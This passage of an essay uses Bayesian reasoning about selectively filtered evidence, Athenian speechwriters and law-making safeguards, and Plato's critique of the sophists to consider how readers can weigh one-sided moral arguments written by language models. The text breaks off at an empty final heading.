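# How institutions cope with hired advocates who can argue either side, and what this offers for AI-written moral argument

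## What an argument is worth when its author would have argued the other side

An advocate is someone who argues for a side because of a role, a fee or an assignment, whatever they believe. Trial lawyers are a familiar example, and so are students in debating competitions. The practice is far older than the modern legal profession. The decider is the person or body an advocate tries to persuade, such as a judge, a jury, an assembly, a debate judge or someone reading an article. Institutions that depend on advocates have developed safeguards, which are rules or practices meant to keep skilled advocacy from misleading the decider. Language models can now act as advocates too, writing a fluent case for or against almost any moral conclusion on request. It is an open question which of the old safeguards would work on them.

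People treat a good argument as a sign that its author looked into the matter and came away convinced. This is mostly sensible, but it can mislead them when the author was hired to argue one side. If a neighbour with no stake in a planning dispute spends a weekend reading the documents and then makes a careful case against the new road, the listener learns something even before checking it. A lawyer hired by the road's opponents would have made a careful case whatever the documents contained.

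An argument can offer a decision-maker two things: the fact that someone made it, and its content, which a reader can check whoever wrote it. If the author was paid to make the argument, the fact that they made it loses most of its value. The content keeps its value, although the author chose what to include.

### When the author would have written it anyway

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrated the general point in *The Bottom Line* with a story about two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner bids higher. Box B's owner wins, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a blank page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with true signs that favour box B. Nothing added above can make that conclusion a better guide to where the diamond is. At most, it is evidence of which owner paid more. A curious inquirer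 lists all the signs before writing a conclusion, so different signs would have led to a different conclusion.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that some reform is morally justified. (Anyone who doubts that moral questions have true answers can read "justified" as "what the reader would conclude after hearing everything relevant".) An honest inquirer writes a strong case for the reform with probability 0.8 if it is justified and 0.2 if it is not. After reading such a case, the reader can apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, and multiply the starting odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 4. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so the reader moves to 80%.

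Now an advocate for the reform writes the same strong case. Advocates are good at writing strong cases, so the probability of getting one is 0.95 if the reform is justified and 0.90 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the reader moves from 50% to about 51%.

That last percentage point is real evidence. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) argues that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one, so even a hired arguer's success counts for a little. But it counts for less as the advocate improves, and an advocate who could always write a strong case for any claim would leave the reader at exactly 50%.

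An advocate's failure is more informative than a success. On the same figures, a skilled advocate produces a weak case 5% of the time if the reform is justified and 10% of the time if it is not, so a reader who sees a weak case should lower their confidence that the reform is justified to 33%. Yudkowsky relies on this in a companion post, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), when he says that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes.

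### Checking the content

None of this is a reason to ignore what the advocate wrote. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) Yudkowsky compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, both making surprising claims about rocks. If each merely asserts the claim, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both set out full technical cases, equally good, and the references check out, the geologist keeps only a small advantage. Once a reader fully knows the argument, learning who believes it adds little:

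P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

By the same reasoning, a sound argument remains sound even if the person making it has a bad motive. For example, if someone hired to argue that it is daytime points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

Yudkowsky attaches conditions to this, which advocates can exploit. The reader has to be able to follow the argument, because otherwise it is only impressive noise. The reader also has to worry about counterevidence that the argument leaves out. A good authority has probably seen that evidence and taken it into account, but an advocate who has seen it has a reason not to mention it.

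### Selective evidence

Selective evidence is a set of true facts or considerations that someone chose because they favour one side, leaving out the rest. It misleads even though every item passes a fact-check.

Suppose ten considerations bear on the reform. Each one favours it with probability 0.7 if the reform is justified and 0.3 if it is not, independently of the others. The advocate examines all ten, finds four that favour the reform, and truthfully presents only those four. A naive reader who starts at 50% multiplies the odds by 7/3 four times, a factor of about 30, and ends at about 97%. A second reader also starts at 50%, but knows that the advocate withheld six considerations and would withhold only those that count against the reform. This reader multiplies by 3/7 six times as well, which leaves a net factor of (3/7)², and ends at about 16%.

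The gap comes entirely from what each reader assumes about how the four points reached the page. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Yudkowsky takes a coin that is certainly biased, either towards heads or towards tails, and asks how likely the bias towards heads is when someone who has flipped it ten times reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads. His answer is almost anything, depending on the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report. The reform example behaves the same way:

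| How the four favourable points reached the reader | Chance that the reform is justified |
|---|---|
| Chance picked four of the ten, and all four favoured the reform | 97% |
| The advocate had room for only four; ten considerations exist | 74% |
| The advocate had room for only four; twenty considerations exist | 53% |
| The advocate had room for all ten and offered four | 16% |

The 74% comes from how often an advocate could find at least four favourable points among ten considerations, which is 99% of the time if the reform is justified and 35% of the time if it is not. With twenty considerations to search, the advocate would find four nearly every time in either case, so four good points would be almost no evidence that the reform is justified.

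People partly make this correction. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory game with 414 undergraduates, divided into senders and receivers. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls from it, and could hide balls but not forge them. The sender earned more the more confident the receiver became that the urn was red.

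When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers on average put the chance of red at 0.82, which matches Bayes' rule. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, receivers were more sceptical and put the chance at 0.64. But fifty draws from either urn almost always include an A, so if the sender always shows the best ball, the right answer is barely above 0.50. Real senders were slightly less selective, which made their messages more informative, but receivers in the fifty-ball version still guessed about ten percentage points too high on average.

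Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found a more basic error, which was to ignore missing evidence altogether. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer showed them the numbers that agreed with their first guess and left out many of those that did not. Everyone had passed a quiz on how the computer did this, yet a substantial fraction just averaged the numbers on the screen. A reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of the missing numbers at all. Neglect also rose when the arithmetic got harder. If the same is true of prose, a reader working hard to follow a long argument is less likely to ask what it leaves out.

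Yudkowsky warns against overcorrecting by dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a dispute well, including the best points on their own side, cannot assume that an opponent has left out further points that support that side. Discounting an argument for being filtered makes sense mainly for someone who is new to a question and has heard only one side.

### Deciding while still unsure

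A reader can remain 51% confident that a reform is justified, but a court or an assembly has to act. It therefore needs a burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the decider remains unconvinced. Suppose the reform's supporters carry the burden. If they only have to show that the reform is more likely justified than not, they win when the decider is 51% confident that it is. If the standard is 90%, they lose even at 74%. Two equally skilled advocates may well leave a decider close to where the decider began, and the burden then determines the outcome, which is why advocates put so much effort into arguing about who carries it. The side that carries it also loses if it presents no case.

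Private readers set burdens of proof too. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right, then finding the rebuttals obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that if false arguments in a field sound as good to him as true ones, their persuasiveness is no evidence, and he should keep the view he started with. In effect, he sets a burden of proof that no argument can meet. He admits that people who never learn to refuse arguments this way, though more likely to fall for cranks, are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

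### Why moral questions are harder

Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, and a DNA test may show a court years later that it convicted the wrong person. Moral arguments can rarely be checked against events in this way. The lives of people who act on moral advice may go visibly better or worse, which is some check, but people who disagree about the advice often disagree about what counts as better. According to the hosts of biounethical's *Are there moral experts*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath holds that moral expertise is in principle no more suspect than other kinds, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify.

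In a comment under Alexander's essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics reports that virtually everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Moral opinion has since changed, and most people now think Butler was right, though no experiment showed it.

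The correction for selective evidence is also harder to carry out. It worked in the example because the reader knew that ten considerations existed. Nobody can say how many bear on assisted dying or the treatment of farm animals, so a reader cannot tell whether an advocate has withheld six or sixty. The reader also lacks the figures 0.7 and 0.3. How strongly a consideration counts is itself a moral question, and an advocate can slant the weights as easily as the list, for instance by describing the same policy as respect for choice or as abandonment. Some people place the burden of proof on whoever wants change and others on whoever would restrict someone's freedom, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them.

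### What changes when a machine writes the case

The most obvious differences between a language model and a human advocate are cost and volume. A human advocate charges a fee and takes days to prepare a case, which used to limit how many polished cases a reader met. A language model writes one in seconds, and can write a thousand variants for a thousand readers. It can also draw on a great deal of written moral philosophy, so a reader should assume that it had more than ten considerations to choose from. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that a receiver who expects the sender to hold more evidence should be more sceptical of any incomplete disclosure. This points towards the 53% row of the table or lower.

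The same author can now write for both sides, which weakens anything a reader might infer from an advocate's willingness to take the case. But someone who has just read a model's case for the reform can immediately get the case against it from the same model, for almost nothing. The reader has to think to ask, though, and Enke's results suggest that many people do not think about what they have not been shown.

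TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that a person who asserts something puts their reputation behind it and can face follow-up questions, while nobody stands behind a model's sentences in that way. This hardly matters for texts that can be checked without trusting the author, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Moral arguments have no such checker, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell good moral reasoning from rhetoric that merely justifies a conclusion. Human advocates also sometimes have scruples. In one version of the urn game, 17% of senders held back good balls that would have misled the receiver, and earned less as a result. Whether a model holds back depends on its training and instructions, which its readers seldom see.

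Readers may still trust AI-written moral arguments. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, cites evidence that people see AI systems as comparable to expert ethicists. How far such arguments change moral opinions is a question for experiments.

### The kinds of safeguard

Courts, assemblies and debating societies have mostly drawn on a small stock of remedies:

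- **Limits on who may speak.** An institution can license advocates, or exclude people with the wrong interests or a bad record.
- **Limits on what they may say.** The usual target is falsehood. A ban on lying leaves selective evidence untouched, since every item in it is true.
- **Limits on length.** A cap stops the richer side from burying the poorer one. It also makes silence harder to read: an advocate who stops at four points may have run out of points or only out of time, which is the difference between 16% and 74% in the table.
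- **A guaranteed opponent.** In an adversary procedure, opposed parties find and present the evidence and a neutral decider judges. An opponent of the reform would bring out the six missing considerations. Yudkowsky describes the theory behind this as the belief that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased one, and he doubts that it suits questions with more than two sides.
- **Duties on the decider.** These include hearing both sides before judging, giving reasons, and applying the burden of proof. An inquisitorial procedure goes further: the decider, or someone acting for the decider, leads the inquiry.
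- **Penalties afterwards.** Fines, disbarment and disgrace can deter an advocate from misleading the decider, provided that someone later finds out and that there is a person to punish.

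## Athens: speechwriters for hire and appointed defenders of the law

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens left most lawsuits, and final decisions about its laws, to large groups of ordinary citizens who listened to speeches and then voted. No trained judge corrected speakers who misstated the facts or the law. The city relied instead on rules about who could speak, for how long, and what penalties they risked. Historians know these rules mainly from speeches that advocates wrote to win cases, and those advocates had reason to describe the rules selectively.

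### How a trial worked

Every year six thousand Athenians swore an oath and became eligible to serve on juries. Each jury had at least five hundred members, according to *The Legal Profession in Ancient Athens* (Chroust, 1954). A magistrate held an informal preliminary hearing, where the parties filed their claims and answers, and then chaired the trial but had no vote. In cases that had already gone before an arbitrator, the jurors heard the witnesses' written statements, and neither side could cross-examine.

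Litigants normally spoke for themselves, perhaps only by custom. Historians often say that a law required it, but Victor Bers's *Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers* (Center for Hellenic Studies) traces that claim to one remark by Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric who wrote centuries later. Chroust thinks jurors suspected that a man who would not argue his own case had a weak one. A litigant could still ask to share his time with a co-speaker, and the courts seem never to have refused.

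Athenian courts timed speeches with a water clock, a jar that drained through a small spout. An attendant stopped the flow while the clerk read out evidence. When the speaker of *Against Stephanus 1*, a speech attributed to Demosthenes, asks the clerk to read a deposition, he also tells someone to "check the water". Disputes over large sums got longer hearings, and a public prosecution took a whole day. The clock kept a fluent speaker from speaking longer than the other side, and limits on the length of AI messages have the same purpose.

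Athenian jurors swore to follow the laws and decrees of Athens, to vote only on the charge, to hear both sides equally, and to use their most just judgment on matters where there was no law. *The Rule of Law in Athenian Democracy* (Harris, 2006) reconstructs this oath from references in the speeches. In about a hundred surviving speeches, Harris finds only two appeals to the last pledge and dozens to the pledge to follow the laws.

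Historians disagree about how well the second pledge kept speakers to the point. Chroust observes that the chairman had no power to stop a speaker or exclude irrelevant evidence, and concludes that many trials got completely out of hand. Harris, drawing on a study by P. J. Rhodes, replies that litigants generally did keep to the charge, though they had a broader idea of relevance than modern courts do. For example, they discussed an opponent's motives or his refusal to settle, which an American court would not allow.

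Both accounts could be true. Nobody could enforce the rule while a man was speaking, but his opponent could remind the jurors of what they had sworn. The surviving speeches may also make the courts look better than they were, because professionals wrote nearly all of them. Bers points out that historians have almost no record of how an untrained Athenian sounded in court. Untrained speakers probably strayed from the point more often.

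### A ban that missed the author

Athenian law banned taking money to speak on someone else's behalf. The ban is quoted in a second speech against Stephanus. In the Perseus translation, it allows the prosecution of anyone who, "while serving as public advocate, shall accept money in any suit", private or public. The same sentence covers people who bribe a court or organise a clique to overthrow the democracy. Its drafter evidently regarded paid advocacy as a kind of corruption. Plato shared this view and proposed his own penalties for advocates.

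The ban applied to the man who spoke in court and did not mention anyone who only wrote the speech. Chroust finds no sign that the law stopped speechwriters from charging a fee, and by the late fifth century speechwriting had become a trade. The client explained his case to a speechwriter (*logographos*), who might also advise him on which legal action to bring. The speechwriter wrote a speech that would sound natural coming from the client, who memorised it and delivered it as his own. Few clients could improvise, so the writer had to guess what the other side would argue and include answers in the speech. He also had to hide his own learning, since a farmer who quoted statutes too smoothly would reveal that someone else had written his speech.

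Hidden speechwriting did more damage than open paid advocacy, because listeners can discount what they hear from someone they know is a paid advocate. Athenian litigants spoke in person so that jurors could see the litigant himself, but this custom concealed the speechwriter. A juror who heard a plain man tell his own story in plain words had no reason to discount any of it, even though a professional might have chosen every word and every omission.

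Nearly one hundred Athenian court speeches survive. Speechwriters wrote 76 of them for clients to deliver (Hansen 2016, *The Authenticity of the Law about Nomothesia inserted in Demosthenes Against Timokrates 33*). They delivered only fourteen themselves. Speechwriters had a commercial reason to circulate their work, and ordinary litigants who wrote their own speeches did not, so these figures do not show that three-quarters of litigants hired help.

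No record of a speechwriter's fee survives. Bers thinks it almost certain that the better speechwriters charged more than most Athenians could or would pay. If so, the ban left rich litigants with an advantage and made it harder to see. Athenians often complained about speechwriters' earnings. When Antiphon, one of the earliest speechwriters, was tried for his part in the oligarchic coup of 411 BC, his accusers said that he had profited from writing speeches for others. He answered that this skill made him powerful in a democracy and that he would have been worthless under an oligarchy, so he had no motive to overthrow the democracy.

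### Selling to both sides

Demosthenes, the most famous of the speechwriters, may have worked for both sides in one quarrel. Apollodorus, the son of a rich banker called Pasio, fell out with his stepfather, Phormio. Phormio defeated him in court with a speech by Demosthenes, *For Phormio*. Apollodorus then sued one of Phormio's witnesses, Stephanus, for giving false testimony about Pasio's will, and Demosthenes may also have written the speech he delivered, *Against Stephanus 1*.

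Plutarch tells the story in his *Life of Demosthenes*, available in English from Perseids (1919). He compares Demosthenes to a man who sells two enemies knives from the same shop to wound each other with, and says he deserved the discredit. But Plutarch lived more than four centuries after the event and introduces the story with "it is said". In the same passage he credits Demosthenes with a speech against the general Timotheus that scholars now tend to think Apollodorus wrote himself.

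Whether Demosthenes wrote for both Phormio and his opponent Apollodorus depends on who wrote *Against Stephanus 1*. Pearson, in *Demosthenes, or Pseudo-Demosthenes, xlv (In Stephanum i)*, an older article that went online in 2015, says that scholars commonly accept the speech as genuine, and that admirers of Demosthenes would be happier if someone could prove it spurious. He allows that writing for both sides may have been acceptable practice at the time. According to Wikiwand's *Against Stephanos*, Jeremy Trevett accepts the speech because its style is closer to Demosthenes' other work than to that of Apollodorus. Douglas MacDowell doubts that it is genuine because he finds it unlikely that Demosthenes would have written for Apollodorus after writing for Phormio.

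MacDowell's reason is weak because it depends on whether a speechwriter would change sides, which is the question at issue. Style is better evidence, but it is not decisive for a man who wrote in other people's voices for a living. Plutarch's story is probably right, but nobody has proved it.

The second speech against Stephanus quotes the ban on paid advocates. Demosthenes did not write the speech, and most scholars think Apollodorus, who delivered it, did. If Plutarch is right, Apollodorus had recently bought a speech on the same dispute from Demosthenes, who had also written for his opponent. Neither man broke the ban through this sale.

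### How Athens changed a law

Political speakers posed a similar problem on a larger scale. A persuasive man could carry the Assembly, the mass meeting of citizens, on a single morning. From 403 BC the Athenians separated decrees, which the Assembly could pass by itself, from laws, which were permanent general rules. Only a special panel of citizens called *nomothetai*, or lawmakers, could enact a law. Canevaro (2016), in *The procedure of Demosthenes' Against Leptines*, reconstructs the process as follows:

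1. The Assembly votes on whether to allow proposals for new laws at all.
2. Anyone with a proposal posts the text at the monument of the Eponymous Heroes, where every citizen can read it.
3. A secretary reads the proposals aloud at each meeting of the Assembly until it appoints the lawmakers.
4. At the third meeting after the first vote, the Assembly discusses that appointment and passes a decree to make it.
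5. Before the lawmakers can enact a proposal, its supporters must get any conflicting law repealed.
6. The Assembly elects speakers to defend the laws that face repeal.
7. If a proposer skips any of this, any citizen can prosecute him.

Demosthenes, in *Against Timocrates* (translation of 1935), explains the purpose of several steps. The public display gives anyone who notices something harmful time to warn others and argue against it. The rule about conflicting laws protects juries. If two valid laws contradicted each other, each litigant could cite one, and the jurors would break their oath whichever way they voted. The delay also makes eloquence less effective, since a proposer who excites the crowd has to win again weeks later, after his opponents have read the text.

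*Against Timocrates* also describes someone evading these steps. Demosthenes wrote it in 353 BC for a client, Diodorus, who was prosecuting Timocrates. By this account, on the eleventh day of the year Epicrates persuaded the Assembly to call the lawmakers together the next day, a public holiday, supposedly because the Panathenaea, a festival of Athena, urgently needed money. When the lawmakers met, nobody proposed anything about the festival. Timocrates put forward a law that let people who owed money to the treasury avoid prison by naming sureties, and it passed. He had never posted the text. This is the prosecution's version, and no speech for the defence survives. But if it is even roughly accurate, a plea of urgency was enough to avoid both the display and the delay.

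### The disputed text of the law

The manuscripts of this speech contain, at sections 20–23, a purported text of the law on law-making. Until recently most scholars believed it was genuine, and many descriptions of Athenian democracy rely on it. According to this text, on the eleventh day of the year the Assembly voted on the entire body of laws in four blocks, starting with the laws about the Council. Laws that failed the vote went to the lawmakers, and the Assembly elected five citizens to defend those laws.

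Canevaro believes that someone forged the law quoted at 24.20–23 long after Demosthenes died. His first argument comes from the manuscripts. Copyists marked every hundredth line of a speech, and this law is one of the quoted documents that do not fit the count, so somebody must have inserted it after the first edition. Hansen (2016), in *The Authenticity of the Law about Nomothesia inserted in Demosthenes Against Timokrates 20–23*, agrees that the law was missing from that edition but not that this makes it a forgery. His article on section 33 gives a good counterexample. Part of Draco's homicide law also entered another speech late, yet it closely matches the copy that the Athenians carved in stone.

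Canevaro (2018), in *The Authenticity of the Document at Demosth. or. 24.20–3*, also argues from the document's content. He says Demosthenes describes a way of passing new laws that could start at any time of year with a single vote, while the inserted text describes an annual review of old laws, on a fixed day, with a series of votes. He also objects that the Assembly could not have elected defenders at its first meeting, before anyone knew which laws the new proposals would threaten. Hansen replies that the series of votes would itself have shown which laws were in danger. He thinks the speech and the document differ only in emphasis, and adds that unusual wording proves little because hardly any comparable Athenian laws survive on stone.

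The argument about timing seems the hardest for Hansen to answer, because Canevaro can support it with inscriptions as well as the speech. Hansen defended his position again in 2019, and Canevaro answered with *On Dem. 24.20–23 and the so-called ἐπιχειροτονία τῶν νόμων* (2020). Hansen thinks only a new find, such as a marble copy of the law or an early papyrus of the speech, could settle the matter.

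Canevaro also suggests that the forgery came from later Greek schools of rhetoric, where teachers made up laws so that advanced students could practise arguing for and against them. If he is right, historians based part of their account of how Athens restrained clever speakers on a school exercise in rhetoric.

We would know most of the procedure even without the document, because Demosthenes mentions the opening vote, the display, the delay, the repeal of conflicting laws and the elected defenders in his own words, in passages that both scholars accept. We would have to drop the annual review and its four blocks, and the firm figure of five defenders, although one well-documented case comes close to that number.

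### Four defenders for Leptines' law

That case began in 356/5 BC. Athens required its richest citizens to perform costly public services called liturgies, but had excused some of its benefactors as a reward. A man called Leptines got a law passed that abolished every exemption except those granted to the tyrannicides, whom the Athenians honoured for killing a member of the last ruling family of tyrants. The next year a citizen named Apsephion went to court to have the law repealed, and Demosthenes spoke in his support. They proposed a replacement that would let anyone challenge an individual benefactor's honours before a jury.

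The law had official defenders. Demosthenes names four, whom he calls very able speakers in the translation on Perseus: Leodamas, Aristophon, Cephisodotus and Dinias. Leptines was the fifth. Aristophon was nearly eighty and boasted that opponents had prosecuted him 75 times for making illegal proposals and had never won.

These men were advocates as much as any speechwriter was, but everyone in court knew who they were and that the people had appointed them, so the jurors could take this into account. Electing them also meant that a law could still be defended if its author was dead, out of favour or no longer interested.

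The openness also let Demosthenes attack the defenders' records. He reminded the jurors that Leodamas had once challenged in court the honours given to the general Chabrias, which included an exemption, and had lost. If the services of Chabrias alone had outweighed Leodamas's arguments, he said, it would be absurd for those arguments to win now against the services of Chabrias and every other benefactor combined. The argument is clever, but the earlier jury had decided only whether one general deserved his reward, not whether Athens could afford to excuse so many rich men at once.

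Some modern historians suspect Demosthenes of misleading the jurors about the procedure. H. J. Wolff argued that the replacement law was a ruse, since a vote against Leptines would not have enacted it and the prosecutors never meant to pursue it. Leptines made much the same accusation at the time. Canevaro defends Demosthenes, arguing that repeal by a jury was the normal first step and that Demosthenes was promising to take the new law to the lawmakers afterwards. Hansen at one point proposed that officials had invented a special procedure for an unusual case. In all these accounts elected defenders spoke before a jury, so none of them casts doubt on the safeguard itself.

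The disagreement does affect the burden of proof. Section 33 of *Against Timocrates* quotes another law, which Canevaro also rejects and Hansen accepts. Under this law, the lawmakers vote first on the old law and then on the new one. In Hansen's illustration, 250 of a thousand lawmakers raise their hands for the old law and 500 for the new one, and the new law passes. The reformer only needs more votes than the existing law receives. In Canevaro's reconstruction, the reformer must first persuade a jury that the existing law should be repealed. If he fails, the lawmakers cannot enact his replacement.

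### Making the proposer answer for it

Athens also put proposers at personal risk. Any citizen could bring a public action against a man who had carried an inexpedient law, whether he had skipped steps in the procedure or contradicted an existing law. If the case reached court within a year of the law's enactment, the jury could impose anything from a small fine to loss of civic rights or death. After a year, the law could still be challenged, but its proposer could no longer be punished. Leptines was safe from punishment by the time of his trial because his first prosecutor had died and the year had run out.

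A hired speechwriter faced no such risk, because his client paid the fine if the case was lost. The proposer of a law knew that a jury might later examine what he had left out, which gave him some reason to be careful as well as persuasive. It is hard to say how often proposers were prosecuted. Canevaro knows of evidence for only six prosecutions over inexpedient laws. Proposers may have behaved well, or prosecutors may seldom have bothered, and many cases must have left no trace.

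Later in *Against Timocrates*, the speaker describes a much harsher version of the idea. Among the Locrians, he says, anyone proposing a new law had to do so with a noose round his neck. If the people liked the law, he went free, and if they did not, they pulled the noose tight. Over a long period the Locrians supposedly passed only one new law. Canevaro thinks the story is probably apocryphal. Even as a legend, it shows the problem with very heavy penalties, since the noose would have discouraged good proposals as well as bad ones.

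### Weaknesses the Athenians saw

In sections 36 and 37 of the same speech, Demosthenes lists the ways these protections could fail. Someone might persuade the elected defenders to keep quiet. The people who would have opposed a proposal might not notice it at the monument, while everyone else read it without paying attention. A citizen could prosecute the proposer afterwards, but the proposer could get the prosecutor to stand aside.

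The failures were alike in that each protection depended on a few people doing a job, and the process carried on even if they didn't do it. To the audience, defenders who stayed silent would have looked much like defenders who had nothing to say. Displaying the text also didn't ensure that anyone studied it, and most citizens had a living to earn.

Demosthenes told the jurors that they, the common people, were "the only honest and trustworthy safeguard of the law", since nobody could bribe them all or induce them all to stand aside. This was partly flattery. Hansen notes that the speech never blames the lawmakers who had passed Timocrates' law, and suggests that many of them were probably on the jury.

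The argument has some force against bribery, because five hundred people are much harder to bribe than five. It doesn't address selective evidence, because jurors who hear the same one-sided speech all miss the same facts, however many jurors there are. A large jury still needed someone to tell it what the other speaker had left out, so it depended on the same few people whom Demosthenes had just described as easy to silence.

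## The philosophers' case against the sophists, and the replies

The Athenian ban on paid advocates did not cover teachers of argument, and by the late fifth century BC a young man with money could buy lessons from teachers called sophists. Plato attacked them in many dialogues. "Sophist" has been an insult for clever arguers ever since, and several recent papers apply it to language models. Plato also proposed the death penalty for some dishonest advocates, while his pupil Aristotle thought a speaker should be able to argue both sides.

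### What the sophists sold

The sophists were travelling teachers who charged for lessons, mainly in public speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) points out that they had no organisation or common doctrine. Some also taught history, grammar or the criticism of poetry. Democracy created much of the demand, since a citizen who wanted influence or feared a lawsuit had to persuade a large crowd. People also watched arguments as entertainment. In one of Plato's dialogues, the sophist Hippias boasts that he regularly enters question-and-answer contests at the Olympic Games and has never lost.

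Protagoras of Abdera (about 490–420 BC) was apparently the first to call himself a sophist openly. He offered to teach men to deliberate well about their households and their city, and grew rich by it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020). Ancient writers report that he believed there are two opposed arguments on every matter, and that he promised to make the weaker argument the stronger. Aristotle says people were right to object to this promise. Aristophanes made fun of it in *Clouds*, a comedy of 423 BC. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* summarises the plot, in which an old man deep in debt sends his son to Socrates' school, hoping to defeat his creditors in court. The Stronger Argument and the Weaker Argument compete there as characters, and the Weaker wins.

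Protagoras's promise to make the weaker argument the stronger may have been more respectable than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Leon, whom several eyewitnesses identify as a thief. The defence then shows that Leon has an identical twin who was nearby and is a known thief. Leon's weaker case has become the stronger one, and the jurors are better informed. But Protagoras probably also taught arguments from likelihood, which need no new facts. A weak man accused of assault says he would hardly have attacked someone stronger, while a strong man says he would hardly have attacked someone weaker, since everyone would suspect him at once. The strong man can say this whether or not he is guilty, so it should barely influence a jury.

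### A worked pair

The best surviving example of opposed arguments is the *Dissoi Logoi*, or "double arguments", whose author is unknown. Most scholars date it to around 400 BC, according to Gagarin and Woodruff's edition of *Dissoi Logoi* (1995), and many think it is a set of lecture notes. Each of the opening chapters takes a pair of opposites, such as good and bad, and argues first that the two are the same and then that they are different.

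*Dissoi Logoi* (translated by Robinson, 1979) begins its chapter on justice by arguing that the same thing can be both just and unjust. Deceiving one's parents sounds unjust, but if a mother needs medicine and refuses to take it, it is just to hide it in her food. It is also just to steal a rope from a relative who means to hang himself, and to break an oath to the enemy if keeping it would mean betraying one's city.

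The author then argues the opposite. If just and unjust were the same thing, anyone who had treated his parents justly would also have treated them unjustly, and anyone who knew that a man was just would also know that he was unjust.

Both arguments are reasonable, and a reader can accept both because they address different questions. The medicine example shows that one kind of act, deceiving a parent, can be just in one situation and unjust in another. The reply shows that it is absurd to call a single act both just and unjust in the same respect. Two opposed arguments therefore need not leave a decider stuck, since comparing them may show that the question was badly put.

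It is hard to tell what the author believed. In the chapter on good and bad he sides with those who think the two are the same, but a few paragraphs later he says he distinguishes them. He is more careful about whether wisdom can be taught. After criticising five proofs that it can't, he adds that he is not saying it can, only that these proofs do not satisfy him.

### A record kept by opponents

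Most of what the sophists wrote is lost. Fewer than ten genuine fragments of Protagoras survive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that many, perhaps all, of the ancient reports about him have some polemical purpose. The reports also conflict. In some, he drowned while fleeing a trial in Athens, but in Plato's *Meno* he taught for forty years and died with his reputation intact.

Scholars disagree about who made "sophist" a term of abuse. *Protagoras and Logos* cites George Grote and Karl Popper, who blamed Plato, and W. K. C. Guthrie, who replied that the word already had bad associations in works such as *Clouds*.

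Plato's dialogues need particular care because he wrote the sophists' lines as well as Socrates's. He often gave his opponents good arguments, but a sophist who concedes a point in a dialogue might not have conceded it in real life.

### Persuading people without teaching them

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates questions Gorgias of Leontini, the most celebrated speaker among the sophists. They agree that a conviction can be false but knowledge cannot. Socrates argues that an orator in court gives jurors a conviction about what is just without giving them knowledge of it. The orator could hardly do more in the short time he has to address a large crowd on important matters.

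In Plato's *Gorgias* (translation of 1925), Gorgias says without shame that he often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after his brother, a doctor, had failed. He adds that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for a medical post. Socrates then gets him to admit that the orator would be more persuasive only to a crowd, meaning "to the ignorant". People who knew medicine would not find the orator more convincing than the doctor.

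The point about knowledge is too broad as a complaint about juries, because jurors who hear an honest speech also leave with only a conviction, having not seen the events. A court has to act on convictions, so it should be judged by whether its procedure makes true ones more likely than false ones. The exchange about the doctor is more useful because it shows that oratory is most worrying when the audience cannot check what the orator says, since his advantage is greatest then. Gorgias's advantage helped his brother's patients, but a doctor had chosen the treatment.

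### Pleasing the audience

Socrates then denies that rhetoric is an art at all. He calls it a knack for pleasing people, a kind of flattery that imitates something better. Plato sets out the comparison as a series of proportions:

| | Keeps it in good condition | Puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Real art of the body | Gymnastics | Medicine |
| Its imitation | Cosmetics | Cookery |
| Real art of the soul | Legislation | Justice |
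| Its imitation | Sophistry | Rhetoric |

If a doctor and a cook had to compete before children over who understood food, Socrates says, the doctor would starve.

This objection applies even to speakers who know their subject. A cook who had studied medicine could still win by serving sweets. Guaranteeing an opponent doesn't help either if both sides want to please, because two cooks competing for the children's votes would only produce better sweets.

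Socrates overstates his case when he treats all rhetoric this way, since politicians do sometimes tell voters things they hate to hear. Later in the dialogue he allows that a better rhetoric could exist, one that tries to improve citizens whether or not they enjoy it, though nobody present can name a living speaker who practises it. His objection is strongest as a point about incentives, because anyone who depends on an audience for votes or fees has a reason to tell it what it wants to hear.

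### Knowing the truth in order to disguise it

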